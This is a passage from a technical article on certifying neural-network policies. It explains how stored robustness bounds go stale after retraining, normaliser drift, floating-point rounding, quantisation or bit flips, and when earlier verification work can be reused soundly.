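- A network trained on census data had 10 fairness certificates, and all 10 properties survived retraining.

The verifier could still prove 47 of the 102 properties. Pham and Sun suspect that the outcome depends mainly on how different the new data are. Their verifier is incomplete, so some of the other 55 properties may still have been true. But a certificate that is only probably true isn't a proof, and a user who keeps all 102 can't tell which 47 could still be proved.

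### A change to the normaliser

A bound can also become false even if no weight changes. Many reinforcement learning programs keep updating the observation normaliser's mean and standard deviation as new observations arrive. The optimiser usually does not change these statistics, so a developer who freezes the weights may forget to freeze them too.

Suppose the two-action policy has a normaliser with mean (0, 0) and standard deviation 1 in both coordinates, which passes observations through unchanged. The box is in raw sensor units, with ε = 0.1. Later the normaliser has mean (0.5, 0.25) and standard deviation 0.5. The observation (1.0, 0.5) becomes

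> ((1.0 − 0.5)/0.5, (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5) = (1.0, 0.5)

The network therefore receives the same input as before and returns the same scores, 1.10 for A and 0.80 for B. But the sensor error is now also divided by 0.5, so it is 0.2 at the network's input instead of 0.1. The first hidden neuron's value h₁ can now range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the margin can range from −0.1 to 0.7.

The policy chooses B at the raw observation (0.9, 0.6), as it did after the bias changed. The normaliser maps this observation to (0.8, 0.7), where both hidden values are 0.1 and B has the higher output, 0.4 to 0.3.

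A larger standard deviation has the opposite effect. If it had risen to 2, with a mean that again left the network's input at (1.0, 0.5), the error at the input would have shrunk to 0.05 and the lowest margin would have risen to 0.2. The stored bound of 0.1 would then have been true but loose. In practice the centre of the box usually moves as well, which can raise or lower the lowest margin.

If the developer had applied ε after normalisation instead, the stored margin would still be true, but it would now cover raw errors only up to 0.05, half the sensor's actual error.

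A normaliser that averages all past observations equally drifts more slowly as it accumulates data. If it has processed only 1,000 observations, 1,000 new ones will make up half of the average, but if it has processed a million, they will make up about 0.1%. Bounds cached early in training are therefore more likely to become false through drift. A policy that moves to a new environment late in training can still shift the statistics noticeably if it stays there long enough.

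### Old bounds inside a new calculation

Recomputing the final bound isn't enough if a linear-relaxation verifier reuses old intermediate bounds.

Suppose a hidden neuron has a pre-activation z between −0.5 and −0.1 over the box, and the margin of the chosen action is 0.15 − ReLU(z). The ReLU always returns zero here, so the margin is 0.15. A training update then raises the neuron's bias by 0.3. Now z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU can return up to 0.2, and the margin can fall to −0.05.

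A verifier that reads the old interval from a cache still treats the neuron as always zero and returns a margin of 0.15. Even if its last pass uses every new weight, including the new bias, the bias has no effect because the verifier has already replaced the neuron's output with zero. The result looks new, and a log would correctly show that the verifier ran on the current weights.

The error can be smaller when the old interval contains zero. This is the case for the two-action policy's unstable ReLU, whose upper line in Fast-Lin was 0.75(z + 0.1). If that neuron's bias rises by 0.2, z can reach 0.5, where the ReLU returns 0.5 but the old line gives only 0.45.

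auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the manual page for the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, describes three ways to supply intermediate bounds. Each of them can produce this failure if the supplied bounds come from an earlier version of the network:

- `interm_bounds` sets the bounds of the named layers "without recomputation". The verifier uses the old interval directly.
- `reference_bounds` makes the library compute new bounds, compare them with the old ones and keep the tighter. This is sound when both sets belong to the same network, because the true values lie in both. In the example, the new interval is −0.2 to 0.2 and the old one is −0.5 to −0.1. Keeping the tighter limit at each end gives −0.2 to −0.1, so the verifier again treats the neuron as always zero.
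- `aux_reference_bounds` uses the old bounds only to decide which ReLUs are stable, and the library recomputes the bounds of the unstable ones. The old interval marks this neuron as stable, so the library has no reason to recompute it.

These options save time when someone bounds the same network repeatedly, and reuse within a single run is normal. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, by default the library optimises only the last layer's bounds when it searches for better relaxation slopes. This is sound because the weights don't change during the search.

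The library's function for saving intermediate bounds returns a dictionary keyed by layer name. A training update doesn't change those names, so the keys in a dictionary saved before the update still match the network's layers afterward.

The input can be out of date as well. If the caller omits the input, auto_LiRPA reuses the one from the last call. CTRAIN, a library for certified training, has a similar option in its IBP function, though the option is off by default. A program that turns it on and then moves to a new observation gets a bound for the previous observation's box.

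*SoundnessBench* gives some idea of how large such errors must be before they cause false proofs. It deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking ε and pulling the hidden neurons' bounds toward the neurons' values at the unperturbed input, then tested them on four small convolutional networks with known counterexamples. The first false proof appeared when the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. The verifiers "proved" every false property for a network only when the bounds had shrunk by 31% to 75%.

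Smaller errors caused no false proofs on these problems, probably because the bounds were loose enough to absorb them. A test suite of known counterexamples can therefore miss a stale cache, and the same error could still cause a false proof for another property with less slack.

### Bounds stored during training

Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the network's weights, so a stored bound may no longer hold after the next update. Training code usually stores data in a replay buffer, which holds past observations, actions and rewards so that the network can learn from them more than once. These entries stay true because they record what happened. A developer might also store each observation's certified margin there to avoid computing it again, but that margin depends on the weights.

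The age of the entries varies widely. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) measured it for GRPO, an algorithm for training language models. The groups of examples in its replay pool were 3.3 steps old on average, and those it used for updates were 2.7 steps old. Buffers for robot or game-playing policies can hold much older data. If a buffer holds a million environment steps and training makes one update for every four, the oldest entries are 250,000 updates old.

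Even a few updates can make a cached bound false. Adam, a common optimiser, usually moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate in one update. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the bias of B would need at least about 330 updates to rise by 0.1, which is enough for a tie. But each update to a large network changes many weights at once. For a neuron with 256 inputs, each between 0 and 1, a single update could shift the pre-activation by up to 0.077 if all the weights moved in the same direction.

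PPO has the same problem on a shorter timescale, because it collects a batch of experience and then makes several updates from it. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that every update after the first uses partly stale data. Its implementation can refresh two quantities before each pass through the batch: the advantages, which estimate how much better an action was than expected, and the hidden states of the recurrent layer, which serve as the policy's memory. Even then, in a pass of 32 updates, the last one uses values computed 31 updates earlier. Stale values may be acceptable as estimates, but a certified bound is a proof about the current policy and must be computed from its current weights.

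Recurrent policies add a problem besides old weights, because the hidden state is an input to the next step. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes a method called R2D2, which stores an old hidden state along with some of the observations that followed. During training, the current network first runs through these observations to rebuild the hidden state as accurately as possible. If a verifier draws its box around the stored hidden state, the box may not contain the state that the current network would reach.

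DQN also keeps a second copy of the network, called the target network, to compute its training targets. The program may copy the current weights into it every few thousand updates. A bound for the target network stays true until the next copy, but it doesn't apply to the network that chooses the actions. DDPG instead moves the target network a small fraction of the way toward the current weights at every update. If that fraction is 0.5%, the original weights make up about 37% of the target after 200 updates, so bounds for the target network go stale gradually too.

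The copy of the policy that acts can also have older weights than the copy being trained. Users of SGLang, a program for running language models, are supposed to load the new weights after each training step into the engines that generate experience. Until they do, a bound computed for the training copy doesn't apply to the acting copy.

A stale bound used only to choose training examples will at worst make that choice less efficient. It can't replace a new bound in a certified loss, because a stored number has no gradient with respect to the current weights. The main risk is that someone will report stored bounds as results. A certification rate that counts the positive margins in a replay buffer mixes margins from many past networks, and it may not be the true rate for any of them.

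### Why spot checks miss stale bounds

Checking the current policy's action at the received observation does not detect any of the three worked failures. This is the simplest version of the natural test for an old certificate, which is to run the current policy on a few observations and see whether it still behaves as expected. After the change of normaliser, even the scores at the received observation are identical to the old ones.

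Comparing the policy's outputs before and after an update gives more information. *RIFAR* (2026) does this for robot policies. It measures how much the actions for the same observations change after 500 training steps, and uses the result to choose which old examples to train the policy on again. A large change is a good reason to distrust old bounds, but a small change at the tested observations doesn't limit the change elsewhere in their boxes.

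A better check compares the network's values with the stored intervals. Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier, ACT, that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within its computed bounds. The same check on stored bounds would catch the stale hidden neuron if its pre-activation had been near the middle of the old interval, at −0.3, because the new value would be 0, which is outside the interval. It would miss the other two failures at the received observation, because the margin there is 0.15 after the change of bias and 0.3 after the change of normaliser, both within the stored range of 0.1 to 0.5.

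Testing random points in the box helps only if the region where B wins is large enough. That region is about 3.1% of the box after either change, so 20 random points would all miss it about 53% of the time. With more inputs, the region can be far smaller. If the margin depended equally on 10 inputs instead of two, and the ratio of the margin at the centre to the largest possible drop stayed the same, B would win at only about one point in 390,000.

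A gradient-based attack would easily find the counterexamples in these small examples, because the margin is a linear function over the box. In larger networks, an attack can fail. *SoundnessBench* kept only the 206 counterexamples that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, nor a second collection of attacks could find. In the two networks it examined more closely, moving a counterexample by less than 0.001 per coordinate on average restored the correct answer.

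*SoundnessBench* trained its networks to hide these points, so the networks don't show how often ordinary training would hide such points. An attack is still worth running, because it can prove that a stored certificate is false.

### Stale caches in running software

The three worked failures are inferred from how bounds and verifiers work, not taken from reports of accidents. The false proofs that *SoundnessBench* exposed aren't documented examples of these failures either. *SoundnessBench* traced the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a wrong assumption in auto_LiRPA about average-pooling layers, which the library's developers have since fixed. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

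One tool in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, caches output bounds between runs. It estimates these bounds by searching for the highest and lowest outputs. The search can miss the true extremes, so Ladner and colleagues call SobolBox's proofs unsound even without the cache.

The better-documented cases involve language models, which store intermediate results for the text they have already processed. These stored results, called the KV cache, depend on the model's weights. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program that runs language models, if a reinforcement learning system loads new weights without clearing the cache, the model continues with the new weights while some of the stored results still come from the old ones. This is the same mixture as in the verifier with the stale neuron.

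Clearing the cache can also fail. According to a proposed fix for vLLM, a command meant to clear the cache after a weight update cleared the local cache but left a separate external store full of results from the previous policy. The proposal calls this a "silent stale-cache correctness hole". PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes a system that labels each entry with the model's version and skips entries from older versions.

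These caches hold ordinary values, not proved bounds, so an outdated entry makes the output less faithful to the new model but doesn't break a guarantee. But they show that a program can load new weights correctly, receive an explicit instruction to clear its cache, and still use results from the old network.

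## Differences between the verified network and the one that runs

Even when no cache is stale, a robot running the same weights that the verifier analysed can compute a slightly different function. The weights define a network in exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds after almost every operation, so the result depends on the number format and the order of the operations.

### Rounding and the order of addition

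Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits, but 2²⁴ + 1 does not, so the processor rounds it to 2²⁴. The result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 if the processor works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. In double precision, which keeps 53 digits, both orders give 1.

The weight file doesn't specify the order in which a neuron with 256 inputs adds its 256 products. The order depends on the library, the processor and sometimes the number of observations in a batch. Some graphics processor routines add partial results as parallel threads finish, so the order can change between two runs on the same machine. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that exchange formats such as ONNX leave out most of these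 details. A verifier that reads only an ONNX file therefore can't determine exactly what the deployed program will compute.

Rounding can also break IBP's endpoint rule, which assumes that the activation function never decreases. SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. If a verifier ran the deployed function at the ends of an interval from 14 to 15.000003, the upper bound it computed would be slightly too low.

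### What outward rounding guarantees

Outward rounding, which rounds a verifier's lower limits down and its upper limits up, ensures that the final range contains the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call this property theoretical soundness, and they use practical soundness to mean that the range contains the output the deployed network computes.

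A verifier working in double precision computes the sum above, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, exactly and returns the range from 1 to 1. That range is correct for exact arithmetic, but the deployed network works in single precision and outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that IBP with outward rounding is practically sound if it uses the same number format as the deployed network and performs the same operations in the same order. In the example, the verifier would round 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴ and up to 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives the range from 0 to 2, which contains the deployed network's output.

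The general argument relies on the fact that rounding never swaps the order of two numbers. Suppose the network adds two numbers that lie in the verifier's intervals. Their exact sum lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Rounding the exact sum to the nearest available number can't take it below the lower sum rounded down or above the upper sum rounded up. The earlier induction over layers then works operation by operation.

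The guarantee also provably fails when the order of additions is unknown. A verifier that subtracts first gets 0, then adds 1 and returns the range from 1 to 1, because no step needs rounding. The deployed network adds from left to right and still outputs 0, which is outside that range. Checking every order is infeasible for a real layer, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time.

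A verifier can instead add an allowance that covers every order of addition. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in a sum of n products to about n × u × the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 256 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the allowance is about 0.0015. The actual error is usually much smaller because many rounding errors cancel. Faster algorithms such as Winograd convolution, which transform the numbers before multiplying them, need a separate analysis.

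Algebraic shortcuts also need an allowance for rounding error. Merging the last layer of the two-action policy gave a margin of h₁ − 0.2 because h₂ cancels, but the deployed network still adds h₂ to both scores and rounds each one. If h₂ were 2²⁴ and h₁ were 0.5, both scores would round to 2²⁴ and the actions would tie, although the merged formula gives a margin of 0.3. In the actual policy, h₂ is at most 0.3, so the error is tiny.

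Szász and colleagues built networks that mislead verifiers by behaving differently when the order or precision of the arithmetic changes. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound, even those whose bounds are correct for exact arithmetic.

### How often rounding breaks a certificate

Rounding hardly matters for an ordinary network whose margin is well above zero. The two-action policy's lowest margin is 0.1 in exact arithmetic. Adding up the largest possible rounding error at each step, including the rounding of inputs and biases, gives a limit on how far that margin could fall.

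| Number format | Significant binary digits | Largest possible loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 24 | about 0.000001 |
| Half precision | 11 | about 0.01 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | about 0.08 |
| 8-bit floating point (4-digit version) | 4 | more than 1 |

The certificate survives in the first three formats. In the last, the policy might still choose A everywhere, but this calculation can't show it.

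Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in larger networks. The certifier tested, by Tobler and colleagues, bounds how fast each margin can change as the input changes. It has a machine-checked proof and computes with exact fractions, but it assumes that the network also computes exactly. Murray ran a PGD attack on every certified test image for three classifiers that used single-precision arithmetic with ordinary rounding, at the radii normally used for them. The attack found no false certificates, so any that exist are evidently not easy to find.

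Murray found false certificates when searching right beside the boundary between two classes. Their radii, measured as straight-line distance over the whole image, were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any sensor error. In half precision, the radii reached about 0.009.

Thin margins can also allow counterexamples at ordinary radii. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs that a complete verifier had verified as robust. They darkened each image until it only just passed verification, then searched for a counterexample under five ways of computing the same convolutions. They found counterexamples for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. On the same graphics processor, they found them for 32 of the 64 images with Winograd convolution and for eight with ordinary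 matrix multiplication.

Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such a thin margin. IBP is usually looser still, so a network that passes IBP will often have more room for rounding error than the bound suggests. This protection isn't guaranteed, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was false.

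They warn against verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary and assuming the extra margin will cover the rounding errors. An exact-arithmetic proof does not limit how large those errors are. Murray shows this with a digit classifier whose weights were altered to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the normal radius, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered photograph classifier, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

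A team that trains its own policy is unlikely to produce such a network by chance, though very large values inside a network are a warning sign. A policy downloaded from someone the team doesn't trust could have been built this way on purpose, and neither a good test score nor a wide certified margin would reveal the problem.

### Proofs that include rounding

Murray's certifier subtracts a second allowance from the margin to cover the largest rounding error at any input within the radius. It can reduce this allowance by running the network once in double precision and measuring the actual sizes of the intermediate values and errors. The table lists the share of test images certified for single-precision networks.

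| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Including rounding weakens the guarantees slightly for the first two and substantially for CIFAR-10, whose inputs are much larger relative to the certified radius. In double precision, it doesn't weaken them at all. In half precision, the certifier can't prove robustness for any of the networks. For CIFAR-10, this is because the first layer has 3,072 inputs and u is about 0.0005, so n × u is about 1.5, and the standard error formula only works when n × u is below 1.

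The certifier also proves nothing about the altered networks at normal radii, which is correct for the images with known counterexamples. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, fast enough for many controllers. But it handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies robustness within a straight-line distance, so it doesn't directly replace an IBP certificate for a box.

Other tools already account for rounding in the deployed network, with mixed results. One of them, GPUPoly, uses linear relaxation and in single-precision mode could certify almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers that Murray tried. But several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

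A more direct approach is to verify the program's source code, which fixes the number format and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. More than one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong, so a "proved" from such a tool deserves little trust, even though source code is the right thing to verify.

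### Quantised networks

Small processors often run a quantised network, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed step size. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, give the example of an 8-bit format with steps of 0.1. It stores 3.75 as 3.8, an error of 0.05. If its largest value is 24.5, it stores 30 as 24.5, an error of 5.5. These errors are far larger than single-precision rounding errors, so a certificate for the original network gives little assurance about the quantised one.

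Quantising the two-action policy shows how irregular the effect can be. Suppose the program rounds the two sensor readings and the biases to the nearest step, while the weights are whole numbers and need no rounding. The margin is still h₁ minus B's bias, and h₁ is lowest at the corner (0.9, 0.6).

| Step size | Lowest h₁ in the box | Stored bias of B | Lowest margin | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
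| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| Exact arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |

With a step of 1/8, the actions tie at that corner, although the certificate holds with both a coarser and a finer step. The coarse versions look very robust because they give the same output for every reading in the box. The coarsest also drops B's bias, so these versions may choose poor actions elsewhere.

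Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, were the first to show that robustness can be lost and regained in this way as the number of bits grows. They also tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons on 244 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two of its 256 levels, and compared the robustness of the exact-arithmetic network with that of each quantised version. At 6 bits, 25.0% of the images were robust for the exact-arithmetic network but not for the quantised one. This fell to 2.9% at 8 bits and to 0.4%, a single image, at 9 and 10 bits.

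Much of the 25% probably has little to do with attacks, because the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of the unchanged images correctly. The 10-bit result is more worrying in one respect, because one of the old certificates was false even though the network was as accurate as the original. An accuracy test would therefore have given no reason to doubt the certificates. Some images were also robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

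Exact verification gets harder after quantisation. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problem for exact arithmetic. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 3 hours 41 minutes per image at 8 bits. Henzinger and colleagues later made such checks up to about a thousand times faster. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, translates the exact integer behaviour into an optimisation problem for standard solvers.

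IBP suits integer networks well. Integer addition gives the same result in every order as long as the sums don't overflow. Rounding to a step and clipping to a range never reverse the order of two numbers, so IBP can bound both by applying them to the endpoints of an interval. It can therefore bound the values that the integer program actually computes. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) applies this to certified training. The advantage is smaller for schemes that store weights as integers but add biases in floating point, such as the one that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen analyse.

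Their own method keeps the original certificate and corrects the quantised network's output to match the original network's. It computes in advance the highest confidence the quantised network can have when it disagrees with the original. During operation, any less confident output is recomputed at higher precision. The final class matches the original network's for every possible input, with about a quarter of the computation. A certificate that the original's class stays the same throughout a box then also holds for the corrected system, if both proofs assume the same arithmetic for the original.

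Small differences in a controller's outputs can add up to large differences in behavior over an episode. In the same paper, an 8-bit version of an aircraft collision-avoidance network produced flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the original.

### Memory faults

Stored weights can also change while the program runs. Radiation, a failing chip or a supply voltage set too low can flip a bit in memory, and an attacker can sometimes flip one deliberately. The damage depends on which bit flips. In a single-precision weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the size of a rounding error, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

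Integer weights can't change that much, but a single bit flip can still invalidate a certificate. With a step of 1/16, the two-action policy stores B's bias as the integer 3, or 0011 in binary. Flipping the second bit gives 0111, which is 7, so the bias becomes 0.4375. The lowest margin falls from 0.0625 to about −0.19, and the policy still chooses A at the received observation but chooses B at the corner (0.9, 0.6).

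Tests with random bit flips suggest that networks tolerate a few flipped bits and then fail abruptly. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), an 8-bit digit classifier had an error rate of 0.39% without flips, 0.77% when each bit had a 1% chance of flipping, and 86.37% when the chance was 5%, which alters about a third of the weights. Limiting the size of the weights and training with random flips kept the error rate at 0.94% when a fifth of the bits flipped. These are average error rates, so they don't rule out a single flip that changes a particular decision.

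To prove that no single bit flip matters, a verifier must cover every possible flip. The two-action policy has 12 parameters of 8 bits each, so a verifier could run IBP 96 times, once per flip. A network with a million parameters would need eight million runs for each observation. Giving every weight an interval wide enough to cover its flips would take only one run, but the bounds would usually be too wide to prove anything. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem for deliberate flips.

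A certificate for the stored weights doesn't cover a bit flip in memory after they are loaded. Comparing the weight file with the verified one at start-up wouldn't detect the flip, because the file on disk is still correct.

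## When earlier verification work can be reused soundly

Certificates depend on many details, so discarding every old result after every change is safe, but it can waste a lot of work. Suppose a team has 10,000 test observations and a branch-and-bound verifier that needs a minute for each. A full run takes about a week on one machine, while the policy may change several times a day. Most of those changes are small, so much of the old proof is probably still close to correct.

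The best argument for reuse is that developers often don't verify at all without it. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) argue that verification from scratch can't keep up with how often developers modify networks. If reuse makes verification fast enough to run after every change, more of the policies in use will have valid certificates.

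Reuse is sound when someone proves or checks a relation between the old problem and the new one. Without such a relation, a copied bound is stale, even if it happens to be true. For example, the new box may lie inside the old one, the early layers may be identical, or the new weights may lie in a range that the old proof already covers. An old intermediate result may also pass a new check on the new network. Training can also accept only those updates that keep the old proof valid.

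### A smaller box for the same policy

A certificate for one box also covers every smaller box inside it, as long as the policy is the same. The two-action policy has a certificate at the observation (1.0, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, which covers x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1. If the next reading is (1.03, 0.5), a box of radius 0.1 around it would reach x₁ = 1.13, which the certificate doesn't cover. The largest radius that fits is 0.07, the old radius minus the shift.

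If the sensor error really is 0.1, a radius of 0.07 isn't enough, but the verifier can certify a larger box in advance. This policy's lowest margin at (1.0, 0.5) is 0.3 − 2ε, so IBP can certify ε = 0.14 with a margin of 0.02. That certificate covers a radius of 0.1 around every reading within 0.04 of (1.0, 0.5) in each coordinate.

A program can also combine certificates. If every point of the new box lies in at least one certified box, and all of those certificates are for the same action, the policy takes that action throughout the new box.

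A soundly reused bound is true but can be loose. For the reading (1.03, 0.5) with radius 0.07, the lowest margin is 0.19, but the cached bound is still 0.1. Reuse is also sound when the property becomes easier to satisfy, because a proof that the margin is at least 0.1 also proves that it is at least 0.05.

### Sharing proofs at a hidden layer

Two input boxes that don't overlap can still share part of a proof, because the output depends on the observation only through the hidden values. In the two-action policy, the margin of A over B is h₁ − 0.2. A verifier could store a box of hidden values with h₁ between 0.25 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 3, throughout which the margin is at least 0.05.

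Now suppose the policy receives the reading (2.0, 1.0), again with ε = 0.1. The first layer gives h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 1.4 and 1.8. Both ranges lie inside the stored box, so the verifier can stop at this layer, even though the new observation is far from the old one.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) calls such a stored box a template. The verifier has already proved that the remaining layers map every point in the template to an acceptable output. For a new set of inputs, it only has to show that all the hidden values they produce lie inside the template.

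They tested this on attacks that replace a small square patch of an image. Proving that a 28-by-28 image of a digit is robust to every 2-by-2 patch takes 729 proofs, one for each position. A patch can turn a black pixel white, so the patched images don't fit in an ordinary box with a small ε, but the hidden values they produce often fit inside the bounds computed from such a box. In one robustly trained network, the bounds for a patch lay inside the bounds for ε = 0.1 in 61% of cases after the first layer and in 83% after the fifth.

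Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons. Bounds become looser from layer to layer, so the hidden box for a small ε grows large enough to contain others. Trained networks also tend to produce similar hidden values for similar images.

To build a template, the method searches for the largest ε it can verify for an image and takes the bounds at a hidden layer. It then rescales the resulting box to the largest size for which the remaining layers still pass verification. With one template at each of two layers, 94.1% of the patches matched, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Four templates raised the match rate to 95.0%, but building and checking them took so long that the average time rose to 3.49 seconds, longer than without reuse.

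Across the tested networks, sharing made verification 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for combinations of small rotations and changes in contrast and brightness.

### When templates save time

The possible speed-up is limited because the verifier still has to compute bounds up to the template's layer. If the template is at the third of seven layers that each take the same time, a match skips four-sevenths of the work. Even if every query matched and using templates added no time, verification would be only 2.3 times as fast.

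Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied why match rates vary so much. If a ReLU is unstable in any of the boxes a template covers, it is also unstable in the template, because the template's interval for that neuron contains the box's interval. When different queries make different neurons unstable, a template covering all of them has so many unstable neurons that the verifier is unlikely to prove anything about it.

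The tool FastCert tests templates before using them. For each image, it tries one, two or four templates at several layers on 200 sample queries. It keeps templates only at layers where the match rate is high enough that they save more work than they add, and otherwise verifies without them.

The table shows results for digit classifiers with plain interval bounds. Each network had 750,000 queries across 10 images, and each query let a chosen set of pixels take any value. The fixed strategy always uses one template at the second and third layers. A speed-up below 1 is a slowdown.

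| Training method | Matched, fixed strategy | Speed-up, fixed strategy | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified against patches, large network | 62.9% | 1.39 | 98.7% | 2.00 |
| Certified against patches, medium network | 28.7% | 1.02 | 92.0% | 1.40 |
| Certified against patches, convolutional network | 52.6% | 0.99 | 68.4% | 1.00 |
| Certified against several kinds of change | 33.0% | 1.03 | 82.9% | 1.10 |
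| Trained on PGD attacks | 0.0% | 0.87 | 40.5% | 1.03 |
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.87 | 0.0% | 0.98 |

The networks that benefit most had certified training. For the standard network, FastCert correctly used no templates, and the 2% slowdown comes from checking whether they would help. Over all 48 combinations of network, data, query generator and type of bound, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy. At best, it was 2.10 times as fast as verification without templates.

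### Conflicts learned during a search

A branch-and-bound verifier can also reuse combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out. For example, it may prove that no counterexample exists in which one particular neuron is active and another is inactive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to record such a combination, called a conflict, and skip it in later searches.

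An earlier proof can be soundly reused if the network is unchanged, the new input set lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. Any counterexample to the new query would also be a counterexample to the old one, and the verifier has already ruled those out.

When the verifier searches for the largest radius it can prove, the method passes conflicts only from larger radii to smaller ones. For example, a binary search might fail at 0.10, succeed at 0.05 and then try 0.075. The conflicts from 0.10 are valid at 0.075, but those from 0.05 may not be, because the box has grown.

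In a test on 1,000 digit images, the average time for this search fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The number of searches that finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

Elsaleh and colleagues also tested the method on a spacecraft docking task with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A second network, called a Lyapunov certificate, assigns a number to each state. If the verifier can prove certain conditions on how that number changes, the spacecraft is guaranteed to reach its goal while avoiding unsafe states. Whenever a proof took too long, the verifier cut the input box in half and passed its conflicts on to both halves. For the 491 queries that needed such cuts, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Another 189 queries needed no cuts, so the method did not speed them up.

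Training repeatedly changes the Lyapunov network, and the soundness theorem doesn't allow conflicts to be reused across versions. Also, if a verifier bug produces a false conflict, every later query that inherits it may skip a real counterexample.

### Unchanged early layers

If a developer retrains only the last layers of a policy, the boxes for the earlier layers stay valid, because IBP computes each layer's box from the layers before it. In the earlier example, raising B's bias from 0.20 to 0.35 made the stored margin false, but the hidden boxes, with h₁ in [0.3, 0.7] and h₂ in [0, 0.3], stayed valid. A verifier that starts from these boxes only has to recompute the last layer to get the correct margin of −0.05 to 0.35.

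Everything between the raw observation and the reused layer must be the same, including the normaliser and the running averages of any batch normalisation. A new normaliser rules out this kind of reuse even if every weight is unchanged. The stored bounds must also hold for the whole input box. During branch and bound, a verifier computes many bounds under the assumption that some ReLU is active, and these hold only in that case.

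When the early layers change and the later ones don't, the later part of the proof remains valid. After the normaliser changed in the earlier example, action A still won whenever h₁ was above 0.2. But the new range for h₁ was 0.1 to 0.9, which doesn't fit inside any template where A always wins, so a verifier that checked the fit would not have reused the proof.

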